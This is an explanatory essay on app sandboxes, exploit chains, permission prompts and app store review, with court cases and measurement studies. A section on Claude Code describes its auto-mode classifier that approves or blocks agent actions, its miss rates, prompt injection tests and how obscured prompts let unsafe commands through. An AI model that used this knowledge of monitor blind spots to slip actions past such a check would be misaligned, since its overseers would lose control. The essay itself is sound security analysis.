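If the notes app skips all this and tries to open the database directly, the kernel blocks it because the file belongs to a different user ID. For some resources, such as network connections, the kernel itself decides whether to grant permission, as Reardon, Feal and colleagues (2019) explain in *50 Ways to Leak Your Data*.

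A sandbox can fail to protect data, such as a user's contacts, in three ways. An attacker can break the kernel or another program that enforces the sandbox's rules. An app may be able to get the data from somewhere that has no access check. Or the check can work as intended and give the contacts to an app that sends them to a stranger.

### Flaws in the sandbox itself

Apps from Google's Android store have broken out of the sandbox. In March 2011, Google removed more than 50 apps carrying DroidDream, malware that used known flaws to gain root access. Android 2.2.2 had already fixed those flaws, but many phones still ran older versions.

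The iPhone attacks that came to light in 2026 arrived through websites and so bypassed app review, but they are still good evidence of what it takes to escape a modern sandbox. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) describes DarkSword, an exploit chain, which is a series of attacks in which each one gives the next the access it needs. Safari, Apple's browser, handles web pages in one tight sandbox and graphics in another. DarkSword had to take over the web page process, escape from both sandboxes and then attack the kernel. It used six flaws, mostly errors in how software manages memory. Attackers had exploited three of them before Apple had a fix.

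Google first saw DarkSword in early November 2025. Surveillance companies and suspected state groups used it against people in Saudi Arabia, Turkey, Malaysia and Ukraine. Once it controlled the kernel, its operators could take messages, saved passwords, location history and cryptocurrency wallet data, regardless of which permissions the user had granted to any app.

An exploit chain fails if any exploit in it fails. iOS 18.6 fixed the browser flaw that DarkSword used on earlier versions, so DarkSword's developers needed another for phones running 18.6 or later. But they could use the same two sandbox escapes on every version they attacked, from 18.4 to 18.7.

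Google reported the flaws to Apple in late 2025, and iOS 26.3 fixed the last of them. Many phones still lacked the fixes when DarkSword became public in March 2026. The phone security company iVerify estimated that roughly 200 million devices may have been vulnerable, according to SecurityWeek. Apple's update policy was part of the reason. Malwarebytes' *Apple expands “DarkSword” patches to iOS 18.7.7* (2026) explains that iPhones able to run iOS 26 had stopped receiving iOS 18 updates, so their owners had to upgrade to iOS 26 to get the fixes. About a quarter of iPhone users were still on iOS 18 in February, according to MacTrast's *Apple Issues Rare iOS 18 Security Update to Block DarkSword Exploit*. After an exploit kit for the same flaws appeared on GitHub, Apple offered the fixed version of iOS 18 to more phones on April 1, almost five months after Google first saw the attacks.

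Old exploits can stay useful for much longer. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes a kit of 23 exploits forming five complete chains and covering iOS 13 to iOS 17.2.1. In February 2025 a surveillance company's customer was using parts of it. By summer a suspected Russian espionage group was using it on hacked Ukrainian websites, and by the end of the year criminals operating from China had put it on fake finance sites. One of the flaws used in the February attack had been public since Apple fixed it in January 2024.

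Apple extended its protection to iOS 15 and 16 on March 11, 2026, eight days after Google's report on Coruna. In *Update iOS to protect your iPhone from web attacks*, Apple says that phones with up-to-date software were never at risk from the reported attacks. That can't be true of every DarkSword attack, because Google found that attackers had exploited three of the flaws DarkSword uses as zero-days, before a fix existed. It may be true of the attacks that researchers had made public by the time Apple wrote.

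Fixes for older phones came faster in the autumn. In late September 2026, Apple patched a graphics flaw that attackers were already exploiting (Kovacs, *Apple Patches Zero-Day Linked to 'Extremely Sophisticated Attack'*, 2026). The fix reached iOS 18 about four weeks later (Kovacs, *iOS, macOS 27.2 Patch 286 Bugs*, 2026). Attackers still find phones that lack the latest updates. In November, the security company Sekoia described a campaign that infected both iPhones and Android phones using only flaws that already had patches (*Known flaws exploited on older iOS and Android*).

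### What a sandbox escape costs

Coruna "took millions of dollars to develop", according to iVerify cofounder Rocky Cole in an interview quoted in Schneier on Security's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (2026). A criminal case gives some idea of prices, though the tools involved may have had nothing to do with Coruna. The US Department of Justice announced an 87-month sentence for Peter Williams, an executive at an American defence contractor who had sold exploit components to a Russian broker. Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything* reports that he signed contracts worth $4 million for eight tools, an average of $500,000 each. The broker was offering tens of millions for Android and iOS exploits, according to SecurityWeek.

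These are prices for the first buyer. Google suspects a second-hand market exists, and the criminals who got Coruna presumably paid much less than it cost to build. They used it to search people's notes for cryptocurrency recovery phrases. The thieves behind the fake Ledger app got recovery phrases by having users type them into the app.

### Data available through an unguarded path

An app can get restricted data without breaking the sandbox if Android fails to protect another copy of it. Earlier research had mostly described how this might happen. Reardon and colleagues wanted to know how often apps in Google Play actually did it.

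Researchers downloaded 252,864 versions of 88,113 popular apps and ran them on about a dozen phones with a modified version of Android. Software tapped and swiped at random in each app for ten minutes while the researchers recorded the app's network traffic, decrypting it where they could. They then searched the traffic for data that the app had no permission to read. When they found any, they reverse-engineered the app to see how it had got the data, then searched all the other apps for the same code.

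| Protected data | Unguarded path | Apps caught sending it | Apps containing the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMEI, the phone's permanent ID number | A file that several apps can read | 13 | 159 |
| The phone's network hardware address | A system function with no permission check | 42 | 12,408 |
| The Wi-Fi router's address, which can reveal location | An unprotected system file, or the router itself | 5 | 355 |
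| Precise GPS location | Information stored in photos | 1 | 1 |

The two columns of counts differ so much because they measure different things. Random tapping misses a lot of what an app can do, so the number of apps caught is a minimum. The number with the code is far too high as a count of offenders. Of the 12,408 apps in the second row, only 748 lacked the permission, and the other 94% could have asked Android for the address. (For the router's address, the paper's introduction puts the number of apps with the code at 5, not 355.)

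The Chinese company Baidu supplied a code library for other developers to build into their apps. When one of those apps had permission to read the phone's IMEI, the library saved the IMEI in a shared file, where other apps with the library could read it without permission. Reardon and colleagues found 20 such apps, with at least 700 million installations between them.

Some of this was clearly deliberate. A library from OpenX, an advertising company, first tried to get the router's address through the official function and used the unguarded path only if Android refused. Shutterfly, a photo service, sent the locations stored in users' pictures to its own server, but it may have done so without wanting to know where anyone was.

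The code was short and didn't require an expensive exploit. A library's author could write it once for hundreds of apps, whose developers might never notice. All the apps came from Google Play, whose reviewers could in principle have caught the code but didn't.

The researchers reported their findings to Google, including the router problem in September 2018, and received a reward. Android 10, released in September 2019, restricted access to permanent identifiers, the system's network files and the locations stored in photos. The fix covered every app at once, but only on phones that got Android 10. When the study began, most Android users had version 6 or older, so many phones probably never received the update.

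### Harm with access the user granted

A sandbox can fail to contain malware even when it has no flaw. In the simplest example, from Blochberger and colleagues, a messaging app with permission to read the user's contacts can silently upload them. Apple's developer guidance describes the Mac sandbox as a way to contain damage from compromised apps, and excludes intentionally malicious software from the threats the sandbox is meant to handle.

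Banking malware on Android makes heavy use of accessibility services, which are meant for people who can't use a touchscreen in the usual way. A screen reader, for example, needs to read the text in other apps and press their buttons. Once a user grants this access to a malicious app, it can read the banking app's screen and operate the app. It does this without opening the banking app's files, so the sandbox separating the two apps remains intact. Any transfer the malware makes comes from the customer's own phone, and may look that way to the bank.

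Anatsa, a family of banking malware active since 2020, works this way. Zscaler, which counted 77 malicious apps on Google Play in its August 2025 report, also found that Anatsa could target customers of 831 financial institutions. Its operators distributed it through apps such as document readers, some with more than 50,000 downloads. The apps seemed harmless when installed and later downloaded the malware as an update, so Anatsa used both the check-to-use gap and access its victims had agreed to.

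The attackers had to get a working document reader into the store and persuade people to turn on one setting, accessibility access. Google can remove the app and scan phones for copies, but another app can request the same access. Android 13, released in 2022, made this access harder to turn on for apps from outside a store. Users can still allow it, and some people with disabilities need apps that use it.

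### What a patch can and cannot remove

Patching a sandbox flaw stops every app from exploiting it, including malware that reviewers haven't found. Attackers can't get around the patch by submitting the same exploit under another name. The patch also makes useless an exploit that may have cost an attacker hundreds of thousands of dollars.

Accessibility abuse involves no comparable flaw to patch. The malware reads the screen through the same functions as a screen reader, so a patch that disabled them would stop both. Google can instead narrow who gets access, warn users more clearly or remove bad apps one at a time. The browser extension that copies Ana's session cookie also involves no flaw to patch, because it uses permissions it needs for its advertised job.

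Some flaws can't be patched. TechSpot's *The first unpatchable iPhone exploit in six years* (2026) describes one in the first code that certain iPhone chips run at start-up. That code is part of the hardware, so the only fix is a new phone. Such flaws are rare, and this one is in the start-up process, not the app sandbox.

A platform can let people at high risk turn off features that exploits often use. Apple says Lockdown Mode, an iPhone setting that does this, protected even outdated phones from the attacks reported in March 2026. In November the research team Calif posted a video that it said showed an exploit working on an iPhone 18 Pro in Lockdown Mode, but it had released no technical details by November 8.

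### Why Mac App Store apps have sandboxes

Apple has required a sandbox for apps in the Mac App Store since June 2012, but not for Mac apps distributed elsewhere. Blochberger and colleagues used this difference to see whether developers would adopt sandboxing voluntarily. Between November 2017 and September 2018 they collected free apps from Apple's store and from MacUpdate, an independent download site. They started each app, waited about 30 seconds and used macOS to check whether it was running in a sandbox.

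| | Mac App Store | MacUpdate |
|---|---|---|
| Apps tested | 8,366 | 4,672 |
| Running in a sandbox | 7,825 (93.5%) | 511 (10.9%) |
| Running without one | 541 (6.5%) | 4,161 (89.1%) |

The paper's abstract gives the store's share as over 94%, slightly more than its own counts support.

The 173 apps that appeared on both sites allow a fairer comparison, since developers whose apps need wide access have a reason to avoid the store. Of these, 94 had a sandbox only in the store version, 53 had one in both versions and 26 had one in neither. Some of the MacUpdate versions may have been out of date or had extra features that a sandbox would block. Still, nearly all the store apps without a sandbox dated from before the 2012 rule, so the rule is the most likely explanation for the gap.

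Requiring a sandbox is useful for a marketplace and much easier than detecting malware. Software can read an app's entitlements and reject it if the sandbox is missing, without working out what the app does. Once developers had to use a sandbox, they seemed to choose entitlements sensibly, and the study found no suspicious combinations. But 65% of the sandboxed store apps could connect to the internet, and updates added entitlements more than twice as often as they removed them.

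The store's rule also worked only if the sandbox started. Six store apps declared a sandbox but ran without one, because macOS misread their entitlements and didn't start it. A malicious developer could have exploited this with very little effort. The six had passed Apple's review, though Blochberger and colleagues think their developers had made an honest mistake. Apple fixed the error in macOS 10.13.5. The researchers blamed the design, in which a Mac app's sandbox starts inside the app's own process. On iOS, the kernel enforces the sandbox and shuts down any app that lacks a container.

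The MacUpdate figures are from 2018, and Apple has since tightened its rules for apps outside its store. Developers now have to submit these apps for an automated malware scan (notarization), or macOS blocks them by default. Notarized apps also need entitlements for things like the camera and contacts. Blochberger and colleagues expected this to change the results for such apps drastically. But notarization doesn't require the full sandbox, so an app can pass the scan and still open most of the files in Ana's account.

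## Do permission prompts stop harmful actions?

A sandbox leaves users to make many decisions about access, and people are not very good at making them. They overlook some requests, misunderstand others, and pay less attention the more often prompts appear.

### From a list at installation to a question at first use

Until 2015, Android showed all of an app's permissions in a list when the user installed it, and the user could accept the whole list or cancel. The iPhone instead showed a prompt the first time an app tried to access one of a few kinds of data, such as location or photos. Android's designers chose the list because they thought people who saw frequent prompts would learn to press "OK" on anything.

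In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues tested whether people read the permission lists. They surveyed 308 Android users online and watched 25 others install apps on their own phones. In the survey, 17.5% said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. In the laboratory, 4 of 24 people looked (the researchers excluded the 25th, who had never installed an app alone), and 10 didn't know the list existed.

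Even fewer people understood the permissions. Each survey respondent answered three multiple-choice questions about what a permission allowed, and only 8 of 302 got all three right. The scoring was strict: an answer had to include every correct option and no wrong ones. But the laboratory participants also did badly on a simpler question, whether a particular app on their phone could send text messages. Nine of the 25 answered correctly, no better than guessing. Of the four people whose app could send texts, three said the app couldn't.

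The lists did influence some people. Five of the 25 could describe an app they had decided not to install because of its permissions, although two of those five could explain hardly any permissions correctly. Five people, not all the same ones, at least sometimes noticed the permissions and understood most of them. Felt and colleagues suggested that this minority might protect other users by complaining in reviews.

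Android 6, released in 2015, switched to asking for permission when an app first needs it. The user can often see what the app is doing at that moment, which gives the request some context. But Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015), in *Android Permissions Remystified*, gave reasons to doubt that asking once is enough. They lent modified Android phones to 36 people for a week and recorded 27 million requests for protected resources. For 75% of the requests, the user had no sign that the app was running, and for 60% the screen was off.

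At the end of the week, the researchers showed participants screenshots taken when an app used one of 12 sensitive permissions. Participants said they would have blocked 149 of the 423 requests, or 35%, and 30 of the 36 would have blocked at least one. Their most common reason was that the app didn't seem to need the data. They may have been wrong about that, and refusing is easier in a survey because no app stops working.

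Participants would have blocked 29% of the requests from apps they were using and 43% of those from apps in the background. Someone who lets a map app access their location while driving might object to it doing so again at night, but with a first-use prompt, approving the first request also approves the second.

Asking users every time would be impractical, because apps accessed location, text messages or browsing history, or sent text messages, an average of 5,111 times per person per day, or about once every 17 seconds. *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (2017) instead proposes software that learns to recognise when the circumstances of a request have changed and asks again only then.

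### Why people stop reading

Permission prompts are very likely to cause habituation, the gradual loss of response to something that keeps happening without consequences. Nearly every request is harmless, and allowing it lets the user carry on, while refusing may break the app. Users face the same base-rate problem as scanners. If one prompt in a thousand is dangerous, a person who approves them all without reading is right 99.9% of the time. Three of Felt and colleagues' participants said they used to read the permission lists but had stopped. At the time, about 90% of apps showed at least one permission warning.

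People have even less reason to read a warning that is the same for every app, such as the one Chrome displays when someone downloads an Android app from a website instead of Google Play. This warning came up in Epic Games' Australian lawsuits against Apple and Google. At a hearing in May 2024, Epic's lawyer asked Sebastian Porst, a security engineering manager at Google, whether he agreed that the text gave users no information for assessing how likely the app was to be malicious. "I would agree with that," Porst replied, according to Sinha (2025), in *Why App Store security is no longer Apple's silver bullet*.

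Such a warning can still remind people that an app comes from outside the store, where malware may be more common, but it can't help them tell a harmful download from a harmless one. In August 2025 the judge, Jonathan Beach, found that Google's restrictions on these installations were disproportionate to the security risks, though not anticompetitive.

### The Claude Code experiment

AI agents can produce far more prompts than phone apps. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked by default before every file change and every command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users approved 97% of permission prompts but only 61% of the plans Claude Code presented for tasks.

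The gap suggests that people will read and refuse a proposal if it seems worth reading. It doesn't show that the 97% were careless, because most commands are harmless and people reject plans for many reasons unrelated to safety. Users' efforts to avoid prompts are better evidence of fatigue. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off.

Anthropic also ran an experiment in which it hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did not run anything dangerous. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused.

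Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, in which an AI model called a classifier approves or blocks actions in the user's place. The classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89%. Readers can calculate the rest of this table from Anthropic's published figures.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
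| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Having the testers check what the classifier allowed would have added very little. They refused 6 of the 116 commands it missed (5%), compared with 15% of those it caught. If the two checks had failed independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116. The numbers are small, but they suggest that people and the classifier tend to miss the same commands.

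Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with habituation. But Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous commands appeared, and the testers who had seen 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers.

The 13.6% refusal rate may be too low. Anthropic ran the study on its own product and published it to justify a new default, so it had an interest in manual review looking bad. The testers also worked in an artificial codebase, where a bad command could not harm them, and this probably made them less careful than developers working on their own projects. But even if real developers refused four times as often, they would refuse only 54% of the commands, well below the classifier's 89%.

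People did much better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). One group of 34 people from outside the software industry approved or refused each of 18 actions by a simulated assistant. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, and participants refused 60% of these. The prompts were in plain language, and there were too few of them for much habituation. More than a third concerned actions nobody had requested, a far higher share than a real user would see. The two refusal rates measure different things, since an unwanted lounge pass is much less serious than a dangerous command, but Yan's result makes it hard to argue that people approve whatever they see.

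### What the experiment leaves open about malicious tools

Anthropic's testers could see the danger in the text of the prompt, but with a malicious tool the prompt may look ordinary. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without prompts, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without making its effect clear. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains, so reading the prompt carefully doesn't help much.

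A malicious tool can also have a plausible reason for its request. Ana would probably let the notes company's browser extension read web pages, since its job is to save them. Anthropic's planted commands had no plausible reason behind them, so the experiment is good evidence that frequent prompts are a weak check on obvious dangers. They are presumably weaker still against disguised ones, but the experiment didn't test that.

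Anthropic's announcement also included a prompt injection test by an outside company, Trajectory Labs, in which none of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models running in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded when the latest Claude models ran with no permission checks, so the result is mostly due to the models themselves, and the test is weak evidence of what the classifier added. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about the security of AI agents, wanted more independent confirmation and was worried about malicious third-party packages, among other cases.

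### How a classifier differs from a fixed rule

A fixed rule has the same result whenever its pattern matches. If Ana allows a code formatter, it can always run, and if she blocks a folder, the agent can never open it. Fixed rules are therefore predictable, but they can't express many of the conditions people care about. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) gives the example of "never commit secrets", which means the agent should not save passwords or keys into a project's history. No permission pattern can enforce this, because patterns don't inspect a file's contents.

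People also write rules that are far too broad. Anthropic found that about 48% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had a rule that allowed any command, or any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. Auto mode ignores those rules while it is on.

A classifier can take the conversation into account. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the steps:

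1. Fixed rules allow actions that can't change anything, such as reading files, along with edits inside the project folder.
2. Everything else goes to the classifier. It sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might talk it into a bad decision, or the output of tools, which might contain prompt injection.
3. A quick first pass flags anything doubtful.
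4. A slower second pass reasons about the flagged actions and makes the final decision.

If the user has only asked the agent to "clean up old branches", the classifier should block it from deleting branches on a shared server, because the user may have meant only local copies. The same command could go ahead if the user had named those branches, whereas a fixed rule would have to treat both cases alike.

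This flexibility comes with mistakes. In early tests, the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that the classifier missed most unauthorised actions when the user's instructions were made deliberately ambiguous. Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier, and its miss rate on a set of synthetic attacks from the safety company Apollo Research fell from 12% to 7%.

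Anthropic acknowledged that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action, and it still advises people to check high-stakes changes themselves. But its experiment suggests that few people are still that careful after 50 prompts.

When auto mode's classifier blocks an action, the agent usually tries another approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to prompting the user. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode by November 2026.

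### When a prompt still helps

Prompts are most useful when they are few, specific and tied to an action the user has just started.

Felt and colleagues recommended reducing the number of prompts by dropping warnings about permissions with no clear risk. The remaining prompts would then be more likely to matter. Treating repeated approvals as a standing preference could reduce the number further. However, in *Let the Agent Do It?*, based on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) warn that repeated approval may just reflect fatigue.

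Showing people fewer prompts is not enough on its own. In Yan's study, another 35 people first set a rule for each of four kinds of action, choosing to allow it, forbid it or have the assistant ask. They then saw an average of about 11 prompts instead of 18. But they approved 67% of the prompts for actions beyond the task, compared with 40% in the group that saw every prompt. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since people who had forbidden a kind of action never saw prompts about it. Even so, these participants left most decisions to the prompts, choosing "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules.

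The evidence for specific prompts is better. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested four prompt designs on 80 volunteers, 20 for each design. In one scenario, the user has told an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent asks to send a file it built from the raw invoices. A conventional prompt shows the action but not the source of the file's contents.

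| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Also the exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing people more information. The last drop, from 32.5% to 24.2%, may be due to chance. Half of the requests were unsafe, so participants had much more reason to stay alert than they would at work. The better prompts took about twice as long to answer as the short one. At half a minute each, five prompts a day are manageable, but a hundred would take almost an hour.

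A prompt is also easier to judge if it follows from something the user has just done. When Ana presses the record button and the notes app asks for the microphone, she knows why. If the same request appears while she is reading, she has a reason to refuse. Sometimes the user's action can replace the prompt, as in the Mac dialog that gives an app only the files the user picks. Felt and colleagues thought such designs might be needed because people dismissed warnings both at installation and during use.

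However, users can't tell from a well-timed prompt what an app will do with the access. A dishonest voice-notes app can ask for the microphone at the same moment as an honest one.

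## Does review add protection once a sandbox exists?

Neither a sandbox nor a permission prompt can distinguish a dishonest voice-notes app from an honest one, so review seems the obvious way to catch the dishonest one. Apple made roughly this argument when Epic Games sued it over its control of iPhone app distribution. Epic replied that the phone's operating system already provides nearly all the protection, whichever store an app comes from.

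### Mickens against Apple's witnesses

Epic's security expert was James Mickens, a Harvard computer scientist. Courthouse News' *Apple Overstates Security Benefits of App Store Business Model, Expert Testifies* reports his testimony that review provides "minimal additional security benefits" compared with the operating system. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers asked whether sandboxing would still work on an app that arrived through a system Apple didn't control. Mickens said it would, because a sandbox restricts a malicious app the same way however the app got onto the phone.

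*Rule 52 Order After Trial on the Merits* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2021) lists scans for known malware, signed code from registered developers, the sandbox and app review as four protections against iPhone malware. The first three don't depend on which store supplies an app, and Mickens based his argument on that.

Much of the dispute was about what counts as security. Mickens was concerned with apps that do something unauthorised. Apple's expert, Aviel Rubin, also included a children's app that asks for a home address, a tic-tac-toe game that requests camera access, and an app that misrepresents what it is. The user may have agreed to everything these apps do, in which case a sandbox would not block them.

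Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, described malware that poses as a dating app, asks for the user's photos, then encrypts them and demands a ransom. The judge found this credible and noted that Epic hadn't explained how an operating system could prevent it. In Mickens's model, the operating system has the user, rather than the app, decide what the app can access. The protection therefore depends on how carefully people answer permission prompts, and they often answer carelessly.

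### What the judge found about review

The judge concluded that distributing apps through a single store improves security even in Mickens's narrow sense, mainly because human reviewers catch apps that trick people into installing them. She thought it was straightforward to compare an app with its description and question its requests for access, but that no computer could do either. Whether computers can do this is much less clear now that language models can read a listing and try out an app.

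Her evidence on malware rates was thin. One industry report attributed 98% of cyberattacks to social engineering, or deceiving people, but that figure covers attacks of every kind, so it is weak evidence about phone apps. A more relevant report by Nokia found that smartphone malware spreads mainly through apps disguised as something else, and attributed Android's higher malware rates to such apps in third-party stores.

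She also called the error rate of Apple's review relatively small, citing an estimate of about 15% from the former head of review. At that rate, Apple would have made nearly 1.4 million mistaken approvals or rejections in 2025.

Mickens agreed that computers have no general way to recognise private information that people type into an app, and that human review can help. He hadn't considered scams and copycat apps, and admitted that they might change his opinion of human review. The fake Ledger wallet involved both privacy and fraud problems, but reviewers missed it.

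Epic pointed to scams and school-shooting games that had passed Apple's review. The judge answered, correctly, that such examples don't show what the App Store would contain without review. But Apple hadn't measured this either, so she found that review helps but didn't estimate how much.

### The Mac as a comparison

Mickens preferred to compare the iPhone with the Mac. The two share a kernel, and Apple advertises both as secure, yet Mac users can install apps that Apple has never reviewed.

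Federighi answered that the Mac has a "malware problem" and that 110 instances of malware had got past notarization, Apple's automated scan, in 2020. The judge gave this little weight because Federighi had said before the trial that he had no data comparing malware in notarized Mac apps with malware on the iPhone, and she suspected him of "stretching the truth for the sake of the argument". She thought that even if the Mac did have more malware, that would only show the limits of scanning, and Apple could add the human checks it uses in the App Store.

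The Mac is a poor test of Mickens's argument. Blochberger and colleagues found that most Mac apps from outside Apple's store ran without a sandbox, so extra malware on the Mac could come from missing review or from missing sandboxes. A low malware rate would show that Macs are safe without either protection, perhaps because criminals find phones more profitable.

Apple could review apps without being the only company that distributes them, which is the finding that matters most for other platforms. Apple wrote in an early document that signing an app "does not imply a specific distribution method" and left distribution as a policy decision. Federighi confirmed at trial that Apple could review an app and then return it to the developer to sell elsewhere.

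### What each court had to decide

Gonzalez Rogers had to decide whether Apple had broken antitrust law, and Apple cited security as one of its business reasons for restricting distribution. She defined the market as mobile game transactions. She found that Apple had over 55% of that market and very high profit margins, but that Epic hadn't proved Apple was an illegal monopolist. She struck down Apple's rules against developers telling customers about other ways to pay, under California law.

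In 2023 a federal appeals court upheld most of the decision, including the conclusion that Epic hadn't proved that Apple could get the same benefits in a substantially less restrictive way. A later appeal, about fees rather than security, is still open. Constantin (2026), in *Supreme Court will hear Apple's appeal over App Store contempt finding*, reports that the US Supreme Court agreed in June to review a ruling that Apple had wilfully defied the order on payments.

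The UK's Competition Appeal Tribunal reached the opposite result in October 2025. The academic Rachael Kent had brought a claim on behalf of about 36 million people, alleging that Apple abused a dominant position by excluding competitors and overcharging developers, who passed part of the cost on to users. The tribunal treated iPhone app distribution as a separate market, in which Apple had near-absolute power.

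Apple argued in its defence that its restrictions were necessary for aims including users' safety, security and privacy, and that their efficiencies outweighed any harm to competition. The tribunal rejected the efficiency argument because the restrictions eliminated effective competition. It also found that the restrictions "cannot sensibly be justified as being necessary or proportionate", according to King's College London's *Dr Rachael Kent wins historic case against Apple*. The tribunal thought competition was more likely to give consumers the benefits they wanted at a price they would accept.

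The Competition Appeal Tribunal refused Apple permission to appeal in November 2025, and Apple applied directly to the Court of Appeal, according to PYMNTS. The tribunal's order of July 27, 2026, in *Dr Rachael Kent v Apple Inc. and Apple Distribution International Ltd* left the damages to be calculated. Apple doesn't have to pay them until any appeal has ended, unless Kent persuades the tribunal to set an earlier date.

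The two courts disagree less about security than their verdicts suggest. Neither found that review is useless. The UK tribunal asked whether Apple's restrictions were necessary and proportionate, and a company can fail that test even if its reviewers catch a lot of fraud. The courts also defined the market differently, which did much to determine the results.

### Google Play compared with other Android sources

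Android allows a better test than the Mac because every Android app runs in a sandbox, wherever it came from. In *How Did That Get In My Phone?* (2020), Kotzias and colleagues analyzed a security company's records from 12 million customer Android devices, covering June to September 2019. The records often showed which program had installed an app. The researchers called an app file unwanted if at least four antivirus products flagged it. The term covers both malware and nuisances such as aggressive advertising software.

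| How the app arrived | Share of all installs | Share of unwanted installs | Share of app files that were unwanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Play | 87.2% | 67.5% | 0.6% |
| Other app stores | 5.7% | 10.4% | 3.2% |
| Package installers, mostly used for manual installs | 0.7% | 10.5% | 2.4% |
| Web browsers | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 3.8% |

Other stores supplied 5.7% of installs but 10.4% of unwanted installs, so an install from one of them is about 2.4 times as likely to be unwanted as one from Google Play. For manual installs, the same calculation gives about 19 times. The last column shows other stores as about five times as risky as Google Play, but it counts each file once, however many people installed it.

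If Google Play without its defences would have the same rate of unwanted installs as the other stores, those defences prevent about 58% of the unwanted installs it would otherwise have. This estimate is rough at best, partly because many of the other stores also review apps.

There are also several reasons why the gap may not be due to review:

- The users differ. Google Play isn't readily available in China, and two of the four worst stores among the ten largest were Iranian. People who install apps manually may knowingly want something that antivirus products flag.
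- The phones differ too. They came from more than 3,000 manufacturers, so they presumably ran different versions of Android, with sandboxes of varying strength.
- The labels are imperfect. One of the most common "unwanted" families was jiagu, a tool for disguising an app's code, which legitimate developers may also use. A store whose developers like such tools will look worse than it is. The researchers also had antivirus results for only 13% of the files and counted the rest as harmless.
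- Malware moves. *A Large-scale Temporal Measurement of Android Malicious Apps* (2021) found that developers of harmful apps often take them to other stores after a removal. Google's screening may therefore raise the rate elsewhere, which makes the gap larger than the harm it prevents.

The unwanted share varied widely among the other stores. It was 0.7% in Amazon's store and 0.9% in Vivo's, close to Google Play's 0.6%, but 10.5% in the Iranian store Bazaar and 11.7% in Huawei's. Huawei's figure supports Rubin's argument at the trial that security is only as strong as the weakest link, but Amazon's supports Epic, since it suggests that a second store can be nearly as clean as the first.

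This evidence doesn't support the view that a sandbox makes review unnecessary. Between 10% and 24% of the devices in the study encountered at least one unwanted app in four months, depending on how many antivirus products had to agree that an app was unwanted. However, the study counted encounters and didn't measure how much harm the apps did inside the sandbox.

### Two claims about Android malware

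Apple says Android has many times more malware than the iPhone and presents this as a warning about open distribution, but the platforms differ in more than their distribution rules. Gonzalez Rogers declined to decide whether Android was less secure, because weaker sandboxing could raise its malware rate regardless of where apps came from. Mickens put the two systems in roughly the same class.

Kotzias and colleagues' data weaken Apple's explanation. Two thirds of the unwanted installs came through Google Play, which screens its apps. If every other source had disappeared without anyone moving to Google Play, unwanted installs would have fallen by only a third. A tenfold gap between Android and the iPhone would have shrunk to a little under sevenfold.

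Google made a similar claim about its own platform in March 2026, reporting that an analysis had found over 90 times more malware from sideloaded sources, meaning those outside its store, than on Google Play. That ratio is far higher than any in the 2019 data. Malware outside the store may have increased, or Google may have left out the adware that made up much of the earlier count.

The figure may also be circular. If Google measures malware with the same scanners it uses to screen Google Play, it will already have removed most of what they can detect there, so the store will look very clean. Malware the scanners miss wouldn't be counted inside or outside the store. An outside laboratory could avoid this problem by checking the figure with its own detector.

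### Lighter forms of admission

Platforms can choose a level of review between full and none. On the Mac, developers can distribute a notarized app anywhere, including outside Apple's store, and Apple can later withdraw its approval and disable the developer's account.

The EU has made Apple adopt something close to the arrangement Gonzalez Rogers described. Since 2024, the Digital Markets Act has required Apple to let iPhone users in the EU install apps from other stores. Apple still notarizes these apps, which on the iPhone involves both a scan and a human check. Reviewers look for malware, false descriptions and threats to safety or privacy, but don't apply all of the App Store's rules about content and business models. These apps run under the same sandbox as apps from the App Store.

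Apple lost a court challenge to the EU's rules in July 2026 (Dent, 2026, *Apple loses legal fight over its App Store 'gatekeeper' status in Europe*). Comparing fraud on EU iPhones before and after the change, with other countries as a control, would test Apple's security argument better than any evidence either court had.

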